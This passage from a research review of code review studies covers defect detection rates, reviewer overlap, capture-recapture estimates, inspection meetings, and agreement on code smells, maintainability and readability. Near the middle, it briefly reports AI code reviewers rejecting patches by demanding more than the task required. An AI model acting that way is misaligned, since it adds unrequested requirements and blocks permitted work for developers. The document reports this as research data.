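None of the experiments in the table varied what reviewers were told to look for, so they can't show how much a warning helps. But reviewers still missed defects when given general instructions. The students had a checklist covering functional defects, and Spadini's tool reminded the developers throughout to report bugs and maintainability issues. The reviewers who began with production code were supposed to review the tests too, but they missed five out of six bugs in the tests.

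*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) injected issues into code and gave one group of reviewers a review that already listed all of them. These reviewers usually kept the complete list in their final reviews. This suggests that reviewers generally miss a fault because they don't notice it, and would accept it if someone pointed it out. The evidence is weak, though, because some of the group may have kept the comments without checking them.

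#### Do maintainability issues get in the way?

Reviewers report far more maintainability issues than functional defects, so untidy code may distract them from bugs. Albayrak and Davenport designed their experiment to test this. All four versions of their program had the same six functional defects. One version had no other problems, and the other three each had ten maintainability issues: ten bad names, ten indentation faults, or six bad names and four indentation faults.

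| Version | Functional defects found, of 6 | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.22 | 5.61 |
| Ten bad names | 2.32 | 4.73 |
| Ten indentation faults | 1.79 | 4.74 |
| Six bad names, four indentation faults | 1.63 | 6.96 |

Students who read the two badly indented versions found 25% fewer functional defects than the other students, while bad names made no difference. One explanation is that misleading indentation makes the logic harder to follow, because indentation shows the structure of a program, such as which statements belong to which condition. This fits the results better than the idea that students simply used up their attention reporting trivia, since ten bad names should then have done as much harm as ten indentation faults.

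The effect is uncertain because it only just reached significance (p = 0.042), students weren't assigned to versions fully at random, and the number of defects found per minute did not differ significantly between versions. Spadini's results are also evidence against distraction. Developers who started with the production code found more than twice as many maintainability issues in it as those who started with the tests, and no fewer bugs.

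### Evidence from real projects

Controlled experiments are small and artificial, so researchers have also looked for the effects of review in the histories of real software. In their survey of 327 studies of code review, Yang and colleagues note that unreviewed changes are twice as likely to introduce defects as reviewed ones. The figure comes from Bavota and Russo (2015), who examined about 87,000 changes to three open-source projects in *Four Eyes Are Better Than Two*: part of Android, the office suite LibreOffice and the scientific program Scilab. For each bug fix, they identified the lines it altered and attributed the bug to the earlier change that had last touched those lines. In LibreOffice, 5.6% of unreviewed changes had led to a later bug fix, against 2.8% of reviewed ones. Across the three projects, between about 3% and 5% of reviewed changes still led to a later bug fix.

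This doesn't show that review halved the number of bugs, because projects don't choose at random which changes to review. The reviewed changes may have differed in other ways, such as who wrote them.

McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, tried to allow for such differences. They studied four releases of three open-source projects: Qt, an application framework, and VTK and ITK, toolkits for graphics and image analysis. For each component (a directory of code), they counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after release. They then used regression to relate that count to how thoroughly the component's changes had been reviewed, controlling for its size, complexity, earlier defects and number of authors.

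Coverage, the share of a component's changes that received any review, was significantly linked to defects in only two of the four releases. In Qt 5.0, 222 of the 1,201 fully reviewed components (18%) still had defects after release, compared with 32 of the other 138 (23%), which was not a significant difference. In Qt 5.1 the gap was much larger, at 11% against 35%.

Participation, meaning how far other people engaged with a change, looked more important. Among fully reviewed components, those with more changes that nobody had discussed tended to have more defects in all three releases that McIntosh's team could analyse. In Qt 5.0, their model predicted five additional defects in a typical component if at least 84% of its changes had been approved only by their own authors. The model rounded its predictions up to whole defects, so they are worst cases.

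These intuitive results did not hold up well. *Do code review measures explain the incidence of post-release defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) repeated a later version of the analysis with the original Qt data and then applied it to six releases of Google Chrome. A review measure could be a strong predictor in one release and useless in the next, and the results depended heavily on which of several overlapping measures the researchers kept in the model. For Qt 5.0, the model explained 62% of the variation in defects with the review measures and 61% without them, and for four of the six Chrome releases the two figures were identical. Krutauz's team discussed the findings with McIntosh, who agreed that review measures were unlikely to explain more than traditional ones such as size and earlier defects.

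Krutauz and colleagues then used a Bayesian network, a statistical model that maps which measures depend on which others, and found no direct link between review and later defects. Undiscussed changes tended to be in files that had already had many defects, and such files tend to have more in future. This could explain the pattern McIntosh's team saw even if discussion prevented no defects.

This is a serious objection to the original explanation, but it does not prove that review is ineffective. Poor reviews may have caused some of a file's earlier defects. If so, a model that controls for those defects will hide part of review's effect. The measure that did best was the number of changes that no major author of the component had written or approved. It was significantly related to defects in five of the six Chrome releases. This fits the experimental evidence that people find more faults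 in code they know, although Krutauz's team considered even this measure's results inconsistent.

Better statistics would not turn any of these correlations into a miss rate, because project histories, like lists of review comments, don't record how many defects the code contained before review. If reviewers catch 18 of one component's 20 defects and neither of another's two, both components are released with two defects, although the miss rates are 10% and 100%. The count after release also leaves out defects that testing caught between review and release and defects that no user has reported yet. Bavota and Russo's 3% to 5% isn't a miss rate either, because it is a share of changes, not of defects. It would be a miss rate only if every reviewed change had contained a bug before review.

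## Do different reviewers find the same defects, and agree that they are defects?

Two people who review the same code separately mostly find different defects. In one company's inspection records, only about a quarter of the defects that a pair logged were found by both reviewers. The two may have agreed that the rest were defects too, but researchers have much less often measured whether reviewers agree about a defect once someone has pointed it out.

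### How much do reviewers' findings overlap?

*The Repeatability of Code Defect Classifications* (El Emam and Wieczorek, 1998) uses inspection forms from a German company that was building a data analysis program of about 30,000 lines. Three inspectors worked in two pairs, and one member of each pair had written the code. Each inspector read the code alone with a checklist, and the pair then met to decide which findings were real defects. Both inspectors had found 99 of the 432 defects logged by the first pair (23%) and 41 of the 173 logged by the second (24%). A few of the other defects may have come up only in the meeting.

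El Emam and Wieczorek attribute the low overlap to inspectors being good at finding different types of defect. Specialisation may contribute, but ordinary misses would be enough to produce the same figures. Suppose two reviewers work independently, each finds a share *p* of the defects, and all the defects are equally easy to spot. Both reviewers then find *p*² of the defects and at least one finds 2*p* − *p*², so the overlap is *p* / (2 − *p*). At a detection rate of 30%, roughly what developers managed on the Pac-Man code in the previous section, the overlap would be 18%. At 67%, the best average for unfamiliar code, it would be 50%. Two reviewers who each found 38% of the defects would have an overlap of 23% or 24% even if they agreed completely about what counts as a defect.

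Adding reviewers shows that some defects are much harder to find than others. In *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method*, Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi had several three-person student teams inspect the same document separately, and also used results from an earlier, similar experiment. The documents were software requirements, not code, and contained planted faults. The last column of the table gives the calculated result for all the teams together if every fault had been equally hard to find.

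| Document and inspectors | Faults | Teams | Found by one team | Found by all teams together | Expected if equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway control, final-year students | 99 | 9 | 35% | 78% | 98% |
| Costume shop, final-year students | 18 | 7 | 39% | 83% | 97% |
| Missile launcher, final-year students | 17 | 8 | 36% | 76% | 97% |
| Missile launcher, first-year students | 17 | 7 | 20% | 59% | 79% |
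| Costume shop, first-year students | 18 | 8 | 23% | 62% | 88% |

Adding teams helped a lot, but they found far fewer faults than the calculation that assumes all faults are equally hard to find predicts. In one of the costume shop experiments, two of the 18 faults each appeared on six of the seven teams' lists, none appeared on all seven, and three appeared on none. Adding a new team helped more than giving the same team longer, since doubling the time from 20 to 40 minutes made little difference.

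AI reviewers also overlap very little. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, three AI reviewers examined changes to the instruction files of coding agents. Human reviewers had raised 1,912 concerns about these changes. Together the AI reviewers reproduced 132 of those concerns, but all three reproduced the same concern in only three cases. That is still more than the expected number, which would be below one if the AI reviewers had found concerns independently and all concerns were equally easy to find. Instruction files are mostly prose, so reviewing them is only loosely comparable to reviewing program code.

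### Estimating the defects that nobody found

The overlap between two reviewers' findings gives an estimate of how many defects both missed. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from biology. To estimate how many fish live in a pond, a biologist catches some, marks them, puts them back and later catches a second batch. If a third of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a third of all the fish.

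In code review, one reviewer's list takes the place of the marked fish. Suppose Ana finds 12 defects, Ben finds 10, and 4 are on both lists. They know of 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different defects. Ben found 4 of Ana's 12, or one third. If he found the same proportion of all the defects, then his 10 are a third of the total, and the total is 30. In general, if the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ defects, of which m are the same, the estimate is:

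N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Here N = 12 × 10 / 4 = 30, so about 12 defects remain that neither reviewer has found.

El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, derive the same formula from a two-by-two table:

| | Ben found it | Ben missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana found it | 4 | 8 |
| Ana missed it | 6 | unknown |

If Ana's chance of finding a defect doesn't depend on whether Ben found it, her ratio of found to missed must be the same for the defects Ben found and the ones he missed. Ana found 4 of Ben's defects and missed 6. She also found 8 that Ben missed, so there should be 8 × 6 / 4 = 12 that they both missed.

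With numbers this small, one shared defect more or less changes the estimate considerably. It would be 40 if Ana and Ben had shared three defects, and 24 if they had shared five. If they had shared none, the formula would divide by zero. Chapman's correction avoids this by adding one to each count and subtracting one from the result: (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1. For Ana and Ben, it gives 27.6.

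#### What the estimate assumes

The formula assumes that the reviewers worked separately on the same version of the code. If Ben could read Ana's comments, he would probably repeat some of them, which would increase m and make the estimate too low. The formula also assumes that every finding is a real defect and that someone has matched the two lists correctly. False positives make the estimate too high because two reviewers rarely report the same false positive. The estimate is also too high if the person matching the lists doesn't notice that Ana and Ben described the same defect in different words.

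The most troublesome assumption is that all defects are equally easy to find. The estimate still works if Ana is a better reviewer than Ben, but not if the defects that are hard for her are also hard for him. Suppose a program has 20 obvious defects and 20 subtle ones. Each reviewer finds half of the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones, so each lists 10 defects, with about 5 in common. The estimate is then 10 × 10 / 5 = 20, which is half the actual total of 40.

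The size of the error has a simple form. Let *p* and *q* be the chances that Ana and Ben will find a particular defect, and let P and Q be the averages of those chances over all the defects. With a large number of defects, the estimate is roughly:

true number / (1 + C / PQ)

C is the covariance of *p* and *q*. If the defects that are easier for Ana to find also tend to be easier for Ben, C is positive and the estimate is too low. C can also be negative, for example if Ana checks the calculations and Ben checks the names. They then find few of the same defects, and the estimate is too high.

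El Emam and Laitenberger simulated inspections of a document with 30 defects to see how large the errors would be. The table shows their results for two equally able inspectors, each with a 72% chance of finding an easy defect and an 8% chance of finding a hard one. The overlap column follows from the probabilities they used.

| Hard defects, of 30 | Defects found by at least one inspector | Overlap | Median error of the estimate |
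|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 56% | −3% |
| 10 | 67% | 52% | −30% |
| 20 | 41% | 43% | −57% |

The overlap falls only from 56% to 43%, while the share of defects the pair found falls from 92% to 41%. Two reviewers who compared their lists would see similar agreement in both cases and might conclude they had found nearly everything. High overlap may therefore mean only that both reviewers found the easy defects.

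#### Is the estimate useful in practice?

Researchers at Bell Labs were the first to apply capture-recapture to inspections, but they couldn't check their estimates because they didn't know the true number of defects. Later experimenters could check theirs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam concluded that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults because software doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions. They proposed correcting the estimate with a factor based on experience.

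Other models allow some defects to be harder to find than others. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, found that most studies had evaluated such models and a majority recommended one of this type, but that experience from real use was lacking. In El Emam and Laitenberger's simulation with two inspectors, the recommended model generally underestimated the number of defects when difficulty varied, the situation it was designed for. They preferred Chapman's correction, although it also underestimated. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that no model is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

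A wrong estimate can still lead to the right decision. El Emam and Laitenberger give the example of a company that inspects a document again if the first inspection found less than 57% of its defects. If the inspectors have found 20 of 30 defects and the model estimates a total of 24, the company will believe they found 83% when they really found 67%. Both figures are above 57%, so the company is right not to inspect the document again. If the inspectors had found only 15 of the 30 and the estimate was again 20% too low, the company would believe they had found 63% and pass a document that it should have inspected again.

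Few teams could use the method on ordinary pull requests, because these seldom get two independent reviews. It is more practical for an occasional audit in which several people review the same code without seeing each other's comments. The estimate is still best treated as a minimum unless the reviewers were looking for different things.

### Do meetings find what individuals miss?

If reviewers working alone find different defects, a meeting might turn up still more. Votta tested this at AT&T in 1993 and found that, on average, about 5% of the faults in 20 design inspections were first found in the meeting. *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives* (McCarthy, Porter and colleagues, 1995) compares this result with a later AT&T study of more than 100 code inspections, which used much the same measure and got 33%. Many of those meetings found nothing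 new, but in some, as many as 80% of the faults were new.

Differences in how developers prepared seem to partly explain this. Some looked for faults beforehand and used the meeting to report them. Others read the code only to become familiar with it and looked for faults in the meeting, so meetings they attended will produce more new faults. McCarthy's team also checked the field notes, which had enough detail for about 40% of the code inspections, and found that only 30% of the new faults had come up during or immediately after a visible group discussion. The others may have come up simply because people were looking at the code again.

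McCarthy and colleagues ran an experiment to separate the effect of discussion from the effect of a second look. In it, 21 graduate students inspected requirements documents in teams of three. Teams whose members searched alone twice and never met found 46% of the known faults on average. Teams whose members searched alone and then met found 23%, and teams whose members only familiarised themselves with the document before meeting found 19%. The experiment included only 13 team inspections, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

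*Investigating the influence of software inspection process parameters on inspection meeting performance* reports a similar result from a larger experiment with 31 teams. It compared each team's list after its meeting with the combined lists that its members had made beforehand. The combined lists contained more real defects of every class, so on average the meetings lost more defects than they added. Biffl and Halling (2003), in *Investigating the defect detection effectiveness and cost benefit of nominal inspection teams*, treat combining the lists of reviewers who never communicate as a form of inspection in its own right, and model how the number of reviewers and the time they spend affect what they find.

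Combining reviewers' lists also keeps everyone's false positives. Grünbacher, Halling and Biffl write that an inspection meeting is meant to agree on the collected defects, eliminate false positives and spread knowledge, so a meeting that finds nothing new can still be worth holding. But when a real defect is dropped from the list, the record doesn't show whether the team forgot it or decided that it wasn't a defect.

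### Do reviewers accept each other's findings?

El Emam and Wieczorek's study is among the best evidence that inspectors judge defects consistently, but it measured agreement about the *type* of defect. Before each meeting, the inspectors separately assigned their findings to types such as documentation, interface, checking or memory. For defects that both inspectors in a pair had found, kappa was 0.66 for the first pair and 0.82 for the second. The first pair often confused "data" with "assignment", and merging those two types raised their kappa to 0.73.

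These are good scores, but they are weak evidence that the inspectors would have accepted each other's findings. The calculation included only defects that both inspectors had already written down, so both already considered them defects. El Emam and Wieczorek also simulated how each inspector would have classified the defects that only the other had found, and kappa almost never fell below 0.6. The simulation assumed that the inspector would have accepted these as defects. In the real inspections, the pair decided together in the meeting which findings were false positives, so there are no separate verdicts to compare.

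Two recent studies did collect separate verdicts, and agreement was much lower. Erata, Zhou and Huan (2026), in *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment*, built a system that compares old code with a written description of what it does. A language model answers questions about the program from the description alone, and the system flags answers that conflict with the code. In one example, the code gives a 15% discount on an order of exactly 1,000, but a faulty description might say 20%. Human reviewers then judged whether reported discrepancies were genuine.

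All five reviewers gave a verdict on 18 of the findings, and they were unanimous on six. Two reviewers picked at random agreed 61% of the time, compared with about 55% expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.13. If each verdict was a simple yes or no, the reviewers split three to two on 11 of the 18 findings. The sample is small, and the faults were in the descriptions, not the code. Still, the question was about what a program does, which is supposed to be easy to agree on.

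In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) asked two software engineers and a technical director to label 60 comments by an AI reviewer instructed to report only bugs and ignore style. Working separately, they labeled each comment as identifying the bug already known to be in the change, making some other valid point, or being noise. Each pair agreed on between 48% and 75% of the comments, compared with the third expected if they had picked labels at random.

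Some of that disagreement was between people who both thought a comment was valid but differed on whether it described the known bug or a different one. Merging the two "valid" labels could only raise agreement, so 48% to 75% is a minimum for agreement on whether the comments had any merit. Pereira and colleagues' main results don't separate these disagreements from those about whether a comment was valid at all.

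Code authors and reviewers also disagree about which comments are useful. Czerwonka and colleagues report that authors at Microsoft considered only 33% of comments useful when the reviewer had never looked at that part of the code before, but about 67% by the reviewer's third review of it. The increase suggests that people who know the same code come to agree more about what is worth raising, though reviewers may instead be learning what a particular author wants to hear. These figures aren't false-alarm rates, because an author can find a correct comment useless.

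### Which functional defects do reviewers dispute?

A test can easily show that the comparison in the discount function is faulty, because the shop's rule is clear. Reviewers have more to argue about if the rule is incomplete, if the fault may never occur, or if they agree on the fault but not on how much it matters.

#### Unspecified behaviour

Suppose a customer buys goods for 95 and pays 8 for delivery. The rule gives a discount on "an order of 100 or more" but doesn't specify whether delivery counts. If the code includes delivery, Ana may report a bug and Ben may see nothing wrong. Running the function can't show whether it should include delivery, so someone has to ask the shop.

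Erata and colleagues ran into this problem when they chose which behaviour to ask about. A company that replaces an old payment system may want to redesign the screens but keep the rules for updating balances. A difference in the screens is intended, but a difference in the balances is a defect. Whether a difference counts as a defect therefore depends on the project's purpose, and reviewers who understand that purpose differently will give different verdicts on the same behaviour.

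Reviewers may also disagree about how much a task requires. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (2026) examined cases where AI reviewers had rejected a patch, including some where they had demanded more than the task asked for. Coders agreed poorly on which objections went beyond the purpose of the change (kappa 0.20, confidence interval 0.01 to 0.42). Because the coders were language models, the result shows only that the written criteria left a lot of room for interpretation. Human coders might apply them more consistently.

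#### Faults that may never occur

Suppose the shop adds a function that divides an order's price by its number of items. An empty order would crash the function, but the checkout page doesn't let anyone submit one. Ana reports a division by zero, and Ben answers that it can't happen. They may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the function has a defect.

The narrowest of the three definitions of "defect" in the first section supports Ben, and the next widest supports Ana. Ben's position also depends on a check outside the function. If a colleague later calls the function from a page without that check, the fault can occur even though nobody has changed the faulty line. A team can avoid some of these arguments by recording what each function requires of the code that calls it.

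#### Severity

Pereira and colleagues' benchmark uses a severity scale on which "low" includes edge cases, "medium" means a partial malfunction, and "high" means that core functionality is broken or the system is unusable in common scenarios. The faulty comparison could be low, because it affects only one order value, or medium, because part of the discount rule doesn't work. It could arguably even be high if many customers add items until they reach exactly 100 to get the discount. The same code can therefore receive different ratings depending on how customers behave.

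A language model assigned the severity labels in that benchmark, so they don't show how closely people would agree. None of the other studies discussed here compared separate severity ratings of the same functional defects, and none tested verdicts on faults that can't occur in current use.

### Do reviewers converge on functional defects?

Different reviewers don't tend to find the same defects, and there is no good evidence that they overlap more on functional defects than on other kinds. El Emam and Wieczorek's charts allow a rough comparison between documentation defects and all others. The second pair of inspectors overlapped on about 39% of the documentation defects but only 13% of the others. The first pair overlapped less on documentation defects than on the others, since documentation made up nearly half of all the defects but less than 40% of the shared ones. The other defects included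 some problems with names and clarity, so neither result isolates functional defects.

There is a better case that reviewers agree on whether a reported defect is real, though it rests largely on indirect evidence. In the same company, pairs of inspectors eventually accepted all 605 defects they logged, although both members of a pair had found only 140 of them beforehand. But the two inspectors decided together, one of them had written the code, and the published figures leave out the findings they rejected. In the experiment on AI-written reviews in the previous section, reviewers also tended to keep the real defects that someone had listed for them, possibly without checking. Reviewers have little to dispute when a written rule gives the expected result and anyone can reproduce the fault. Agreement was low in the two studies with separate verdicts, which suggests that many alleged defects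 in practice are less clear.

A direct test would have several reviewers examine the same code independently, then have each of them separately judge everyone's findings, with some false ones mixed in. It would include both functional defects and maintainability issues, so that researchers could compare agreement on the two. None of the studies above did this. OpenAI's study of an AI critic, covered in a later section, measured agreement on reference bugs, but knowing the bug in advance makes the judgement easier.

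Anyone who combines several people's reviews can lose real defects by keeping only those that at least two reviewers found independently. At the German company, that rule would have discarded 465 of the 605 defects (77%), all of which the inspectors accepted as real after discussing them.

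## How closely do reviewers agree on readability, maintainability and design?

How closely reviewers agree on readability, maintainability and design depends on exactly what they are asked. Finnish students who rated the same ten pieces of code largely agreed on which were too long, but agreed much less on which were in the wrong place or needed restructuring. Agreement on readability is usually low too.

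Most of the evidence comes from studies in which researchers chose the code and asked people to score it or give a yes-or-no verdict. These studies don't show whether reviewers would have raised the same points unprompted. Many use code smells, which are named patterns that programmers take as signs of poor structure, such as an overlong method.

### One set of code, several questions

Mäntylä (2005), in *Two Experiments on Subjective Evaluation of Code Evolvability*, kept the raters and the code the same and varied the question. He wrote a Java program of about 1,000 lines for recording family trees, and deliberately made some parts worse than others. Students at Helsinki University of Technology, most of whom had worked in software development for at least a year, then rated ten of its methods. A method is a function that belongs to a class, and a class combines data with the methods that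 use it. The students had five minutes per method to rate three smells on a seven-point scale:

- **Long method:** the method is too long and tries to do several things.
- **Long parameter list:** the method needs too many separate inputs.
- **Feature envy:** the method mostly uses another class's data, and may belong in that class.

They also rated on a five-point scale whether they would refactor the method, meaning restructure it without changing its behaviour. A year later, 36 other students answered only the refactoring question about the same ten methods and gave their reasons.

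| Question | Raters | Kendall's W | Average correlation between two raters | Variation explained by code metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long parameter list | 46 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 76% |
| Long method | 46 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 71% |
| Refactor? (second experiment) | 36 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 26% |
| Refactor? (first experiment) | 45 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 32% |
| Feature envy | 44 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 10% |

Kendall's W measures how similarly the raters ranked the ten methods. With this many raters, random rankings would give a W of about 0.02 or 0.03, so even the students agreed on feature envy more than they would have by chance. The fourth column shows the approximate correlation between two raters' rankings, calculated from W.

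For comparison, Mäntylä calculated W for the five judges at a 2004 World Cup ski-jumping competition and got 0.89. Random rankings give a higher W when there are fewer raters, so it is fairer to compare the correlations, which were about 0.86 for the judges and 0.81 for the students on parameter lists. The students had heard a 20-minute lecture on code smells. Mäntylä had expected high agreement on all the questions.

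#### What the students were responding to

The last column of the table shows how well six simple measurements of the code, such as its number of lines and parameters, predicted the ratings. Unsurprisingly, the number of parameters almost determined the ratings for long parameter lists. The number of lines was the best predictor for long methods, which is more surprising because the handout described long methods as hard to understand, hard to reuse and trying to do several things, and gave no limit on the number of lines. The students may have judged length because it was easier than judging whether a method fit that description, or the longer methods may really have been doing more things.

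Feature envy can also be partly measured by counting how often a method uses another class, but deciding whether to move the method requires an opinion about what each class is for. Suppose the online shop has a method in its `Order` class that works out a discount from the customer's country, membership and past purchases. Ana and Ben agree on how often the method uses each class. Ana wants to move it to the `Customer` class because it uses the customer's data, while Ben wants to leave it because discounts are part of an order.

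The students may have agreed little about feature envy simply because some of them didn't fully understand the term. Three of the 46 said so, and others may have had the same problem without mentioning it. The ten methods may also have differed less in feature envy than in length. They ranged from 9 to 84 lines and from no parameters to six, so some differences were obvious. If they had all been about 20 lines long, the students would probably have agreed less about length too. Similarity between the methods is a weaker explanation for disagreement on the refactoring question, because Mäntylä had deliberately varied the quality of the code.

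Mäntylä points out that a method's measurements are the same for every rater, so they can't predict differences between raters. Low agreement therefore guarantees a low figure in the metrics column, which means the column isn't independent evidence that countable features lead raters to agree.

#### Deciding whether to refactor

The students tended to want to refactor a method when they saw smells in it, but they didn't all see the same smells. In the first experiment, a student's own ratings of the three smells explained 62% of the variation in refactoring decisions, about twice as much as the code metrics did.

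The second group agreed slightly more about refactoring than the first, even though only the first had descriptions of the smells. This suggests that a shared vocabulary isn't enough to produce agreement, although the groups also differed in other ways, such as whether they had a time limit.

The second group's reasons show that the problems reviewers mention can depend heavily on what they are asked. One method, which checked whether a person matched a set of search criteria, had six parameters, the most of any of the ten methods. Only one of the 36 students complained about that. Seventeen objected to its single long statement, two noticed that it belonged in a different class, and seven thought the method was fine. The first group had agreed closely about parameter lists when asked about them, but hardly anyone in the second group brought them up. Two students contradicted each other about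 another method, one writing that its code was well grouped and the other that it was poorly grouped.

### Agreeing on the order but not on the limit

Kendall's W measures only how similarly reviewers rank items, so it doesn't reflect differences in strictness, which matter when a reviewer decides whether to request a change. If Ana considers a method too long at 30 lines and Ben at 60, they can rank every method identically, giving a W of 1, and still disagree about whether methods between 30 and 60 lines are too long.

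When people judge whether code has a particular smell, they can agree no more than chance would predict. In *Analysing Agreement among Different Evaluators in God Class and Feature Envy Detection*, Alkharabsheh, Alawadi and colleagues surveyed 92 people from 20 countries, a little over half of them academics. Each looked at five classes from Apache Lucene, a search library, and marked any that had feature envy or were a "god class", which does too much of a program's work and usually has too many variables and too much code. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance, was −0.005 for god class and 0.013 for feature envy.

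Inexperience explains little of the disagreement. About a fifth of the respondents had no experience with code smells, but excluding them raised kappa for god class only to 0.019. The 23 European respondents agreed more on god class, with a kappa of 0.18, but that is still low. A bigger problem is that the survey used only five classes from one project. If all five were borderline cases, the result is weak evidence of how people would judge a class of 5,000 lines.

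Automatic tools also differ in which classes they identify as god classes. Alkharabsheh and colleagues ran five detection tools on 12,587 classes from 24 projects. The strictest tool reported 159 god classes and the most liberal 1,235, and only 24 classes appeared in all five tools' results. Each tool applies fixed rules, so the differences must come from what the tools' makers chose to measure and where they set the limits.

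#### Newer evidence from language models

*Beyond Strict Rules* (Souza, Santana and colleagues, 2026) appears to support the idea that people agree most about simple, size-related smells. In the study, 76 final-year students rated 268 possible examples of nine smells, with at least two students per example. An example counted as a smell if its average rating was above 3 out of 5. The researchers then tested how well four language models could reproduce these labels. They concluded that the models did well on structurally simple smells, such as large classes and long methods, and badly on ones that depend on context.

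The study doesn't measure how much the students agreed with one another. Good model scores would be indirect evidence of agreement, because a model can't consistently reproduce labels that depend on which students did the rating. The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of smells a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct, and 1 is perfect.

A high F1 score is easier to get when smells are common. The last column of the table shows the F1 score of a detector that labels every example a smell.

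| Smell | Examples the students considered smells | Best model's F1 | F1 for calling everything a smell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data class (holds data but does little with it) | 17 of 29 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Large class | 20 of 30 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Long method | 25 of 30 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Long parameter list | 16 of 30 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Refused bequest (ignores most of what it inherits from another class) | 10 of 30 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

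The best model clearly beat this crude detector on data classes and large classes, but on the other seven smells it did only slightly better, about the same or worse. The high score for long methods therefore mostly reflects how many of the examples the students had labelled as smells. Newer models have also surpassed the four in the study. The results for data classes and large classes are some evidence that people judge them by a shared standard, but the study as a whole only weakly supports a division between simple and complex smells.

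Parameters are easy to count, and Mäntylä's students agreed more about long parameter lists than about anything else. Yet one conventional tool scored 0.73 on these lists and another only 0.36. The most likely explanation is again disagreement about where to set the limit, since people can agree that six parameters are worse than four without agreeing that four are too many.

### How professionals rate maintainability

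Professionals disagree often about maintainability, but seldom by much. The largest set of ratings comes from Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner (2020), in *Defining a Software Maintainability Dataset*. They recruited 70 software analysts, researchers and developers, including employees of Airbus, BMW, Facebook and Oracle, who submitted 1,976 ratings. The final dataset covers 519 Java classes from five open-source and four commercial projects, each with at least three ratings. For every class, the raters responded to five statements:

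- The code is easy to read.
- Its meaning is clear.
- It is complex.
- It should be split into smaller pieces.
- Overall, it is maintainable.

They could agree or disagree strongly or weakly, and there was no neutral option.

Schnappinger and colleagues compared every pair of ratings of the same class, 2,872 pairs in all. In 73% of the pairs, the raters differed on at least one of the five statements. This is less disagreement than it sounds, because a difference as small as "strongly agree" versus "weakly agree" on a single statement is enough to count. If two raters had a 77% chance of giving the same answer to each statement, independently of the others, they would give five identical answers only 27% of the time (0.77⁵) and differ somewhere in the other 73%. The true rate of agreement on a single statement is probably below 77%, because someone who finds a class hard to read is also likely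 to find it complex, so disagreements tend to occur together.

To measure serious disagreement, Schnappinger and colleagues added up each pair's differences on all five statements. The total was more than 5 points, or over one point per statement on average, in 17% of pairs, and more than 10 points in about 1%. In one extreme case, two raters gave almost opposite answers about a class that had good documentation but unhelpful variable names, and a mix of simple and complex methods.

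The 17% may make agreement look better than it is, because the raters judged most of the code favourably. In the combined ratings, 53% of the classes had the best possible score for overall maintainability and another 25% had the second best. If two people picked their answers at random in those proportions, they would give the same answer 37% of the time and differ by about one point on average. A pair's disagreement therefore counts as substantial only if it is larger than the typical difference between two guessers. The professionals probably did better than guessing, since far fewer than half of the pairs disagreed that much, but the percentages aren't corrected for chance, so they don't measure how much better.

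People who see the same qualities in a class nearly always rate its overall maintainability the same. Schnappinger and colleagues found 24 cases in which raters gave identical answers to the first four statements but differed on overall maintainability. If each case is one pair, that is 3% of the 789 pairs who agreed on the first four. Many of those pairs were probably rating obviously good code, which is easy to agree on. Still, the result resembles Mäntylä's finding about refactoring that people differ more in how they see the code than in what they conclude from it.

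Raters from the same company disagreed substantially in 9.9% of pairs, compared with 17% of all pairs. Colleagues may have had similar tastes or known the same kind of software. The next section covers whether working together brings people's judgements closer.

### How readable is it?

Agreement on readability is usually low, even for a few lines of code. Much of the research uses an early set of ratings collected by Buse and Weimer, who asked 120 people, mostly computer science students, to score 100 short pieces of Java from 1 to 5. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues, 2024) describes the agreement between these raters as only moderate.

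A later analysis suggests that even "moderate" overstates the agreement. In *Personalized Code Readability Assessment*, Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025) merged the five scores into three labels: unreadable, neutral and readable. The most popular label for each piece of code matched an individual rater's label only 47% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. Two randomly chosen raters can't have agreed more often than 47% of the time, because the most popular label is the best single guess at any rater's answer. In another dataset, in which nine students rated 200 complete methods, the most popular label was right 64% of the time. Ratings of one fragment in Buse and Weimer's collection covered the full scale, from 1 to 5. Vitale and colleagues suggest that some raters liked its brevity while others disliked its poor indentation and obscure names.

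Average scores can be informative even when individuals disagree this much, because personal differences tend to cancel out across 120 raters. Buse and Weimer built a program that predicted readability from features of the code, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.63 with the average human score. That correlation doesn't measure how closely two people agree, and an individual reviewer may still find code with a good predicted score hard to read.

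#### Code written by AI

Sergeyuk and colleagues measured how closely programmers, rather than mostly students, agreed on the readability of AI-written code. They had ChatGPT 3.5 solve short programming puzzles in Java and kept 120 solutions that ran and were no longer than 50 lines. The 390 programmers surveyed rated an average of seven solutions each. To give them all the same idea of what readability meant, the researchers had them score each solution on 12 aspects, such as naming, nesting and structure, before deciding whether it was readable. The aspects came from interviews with 15 developers.

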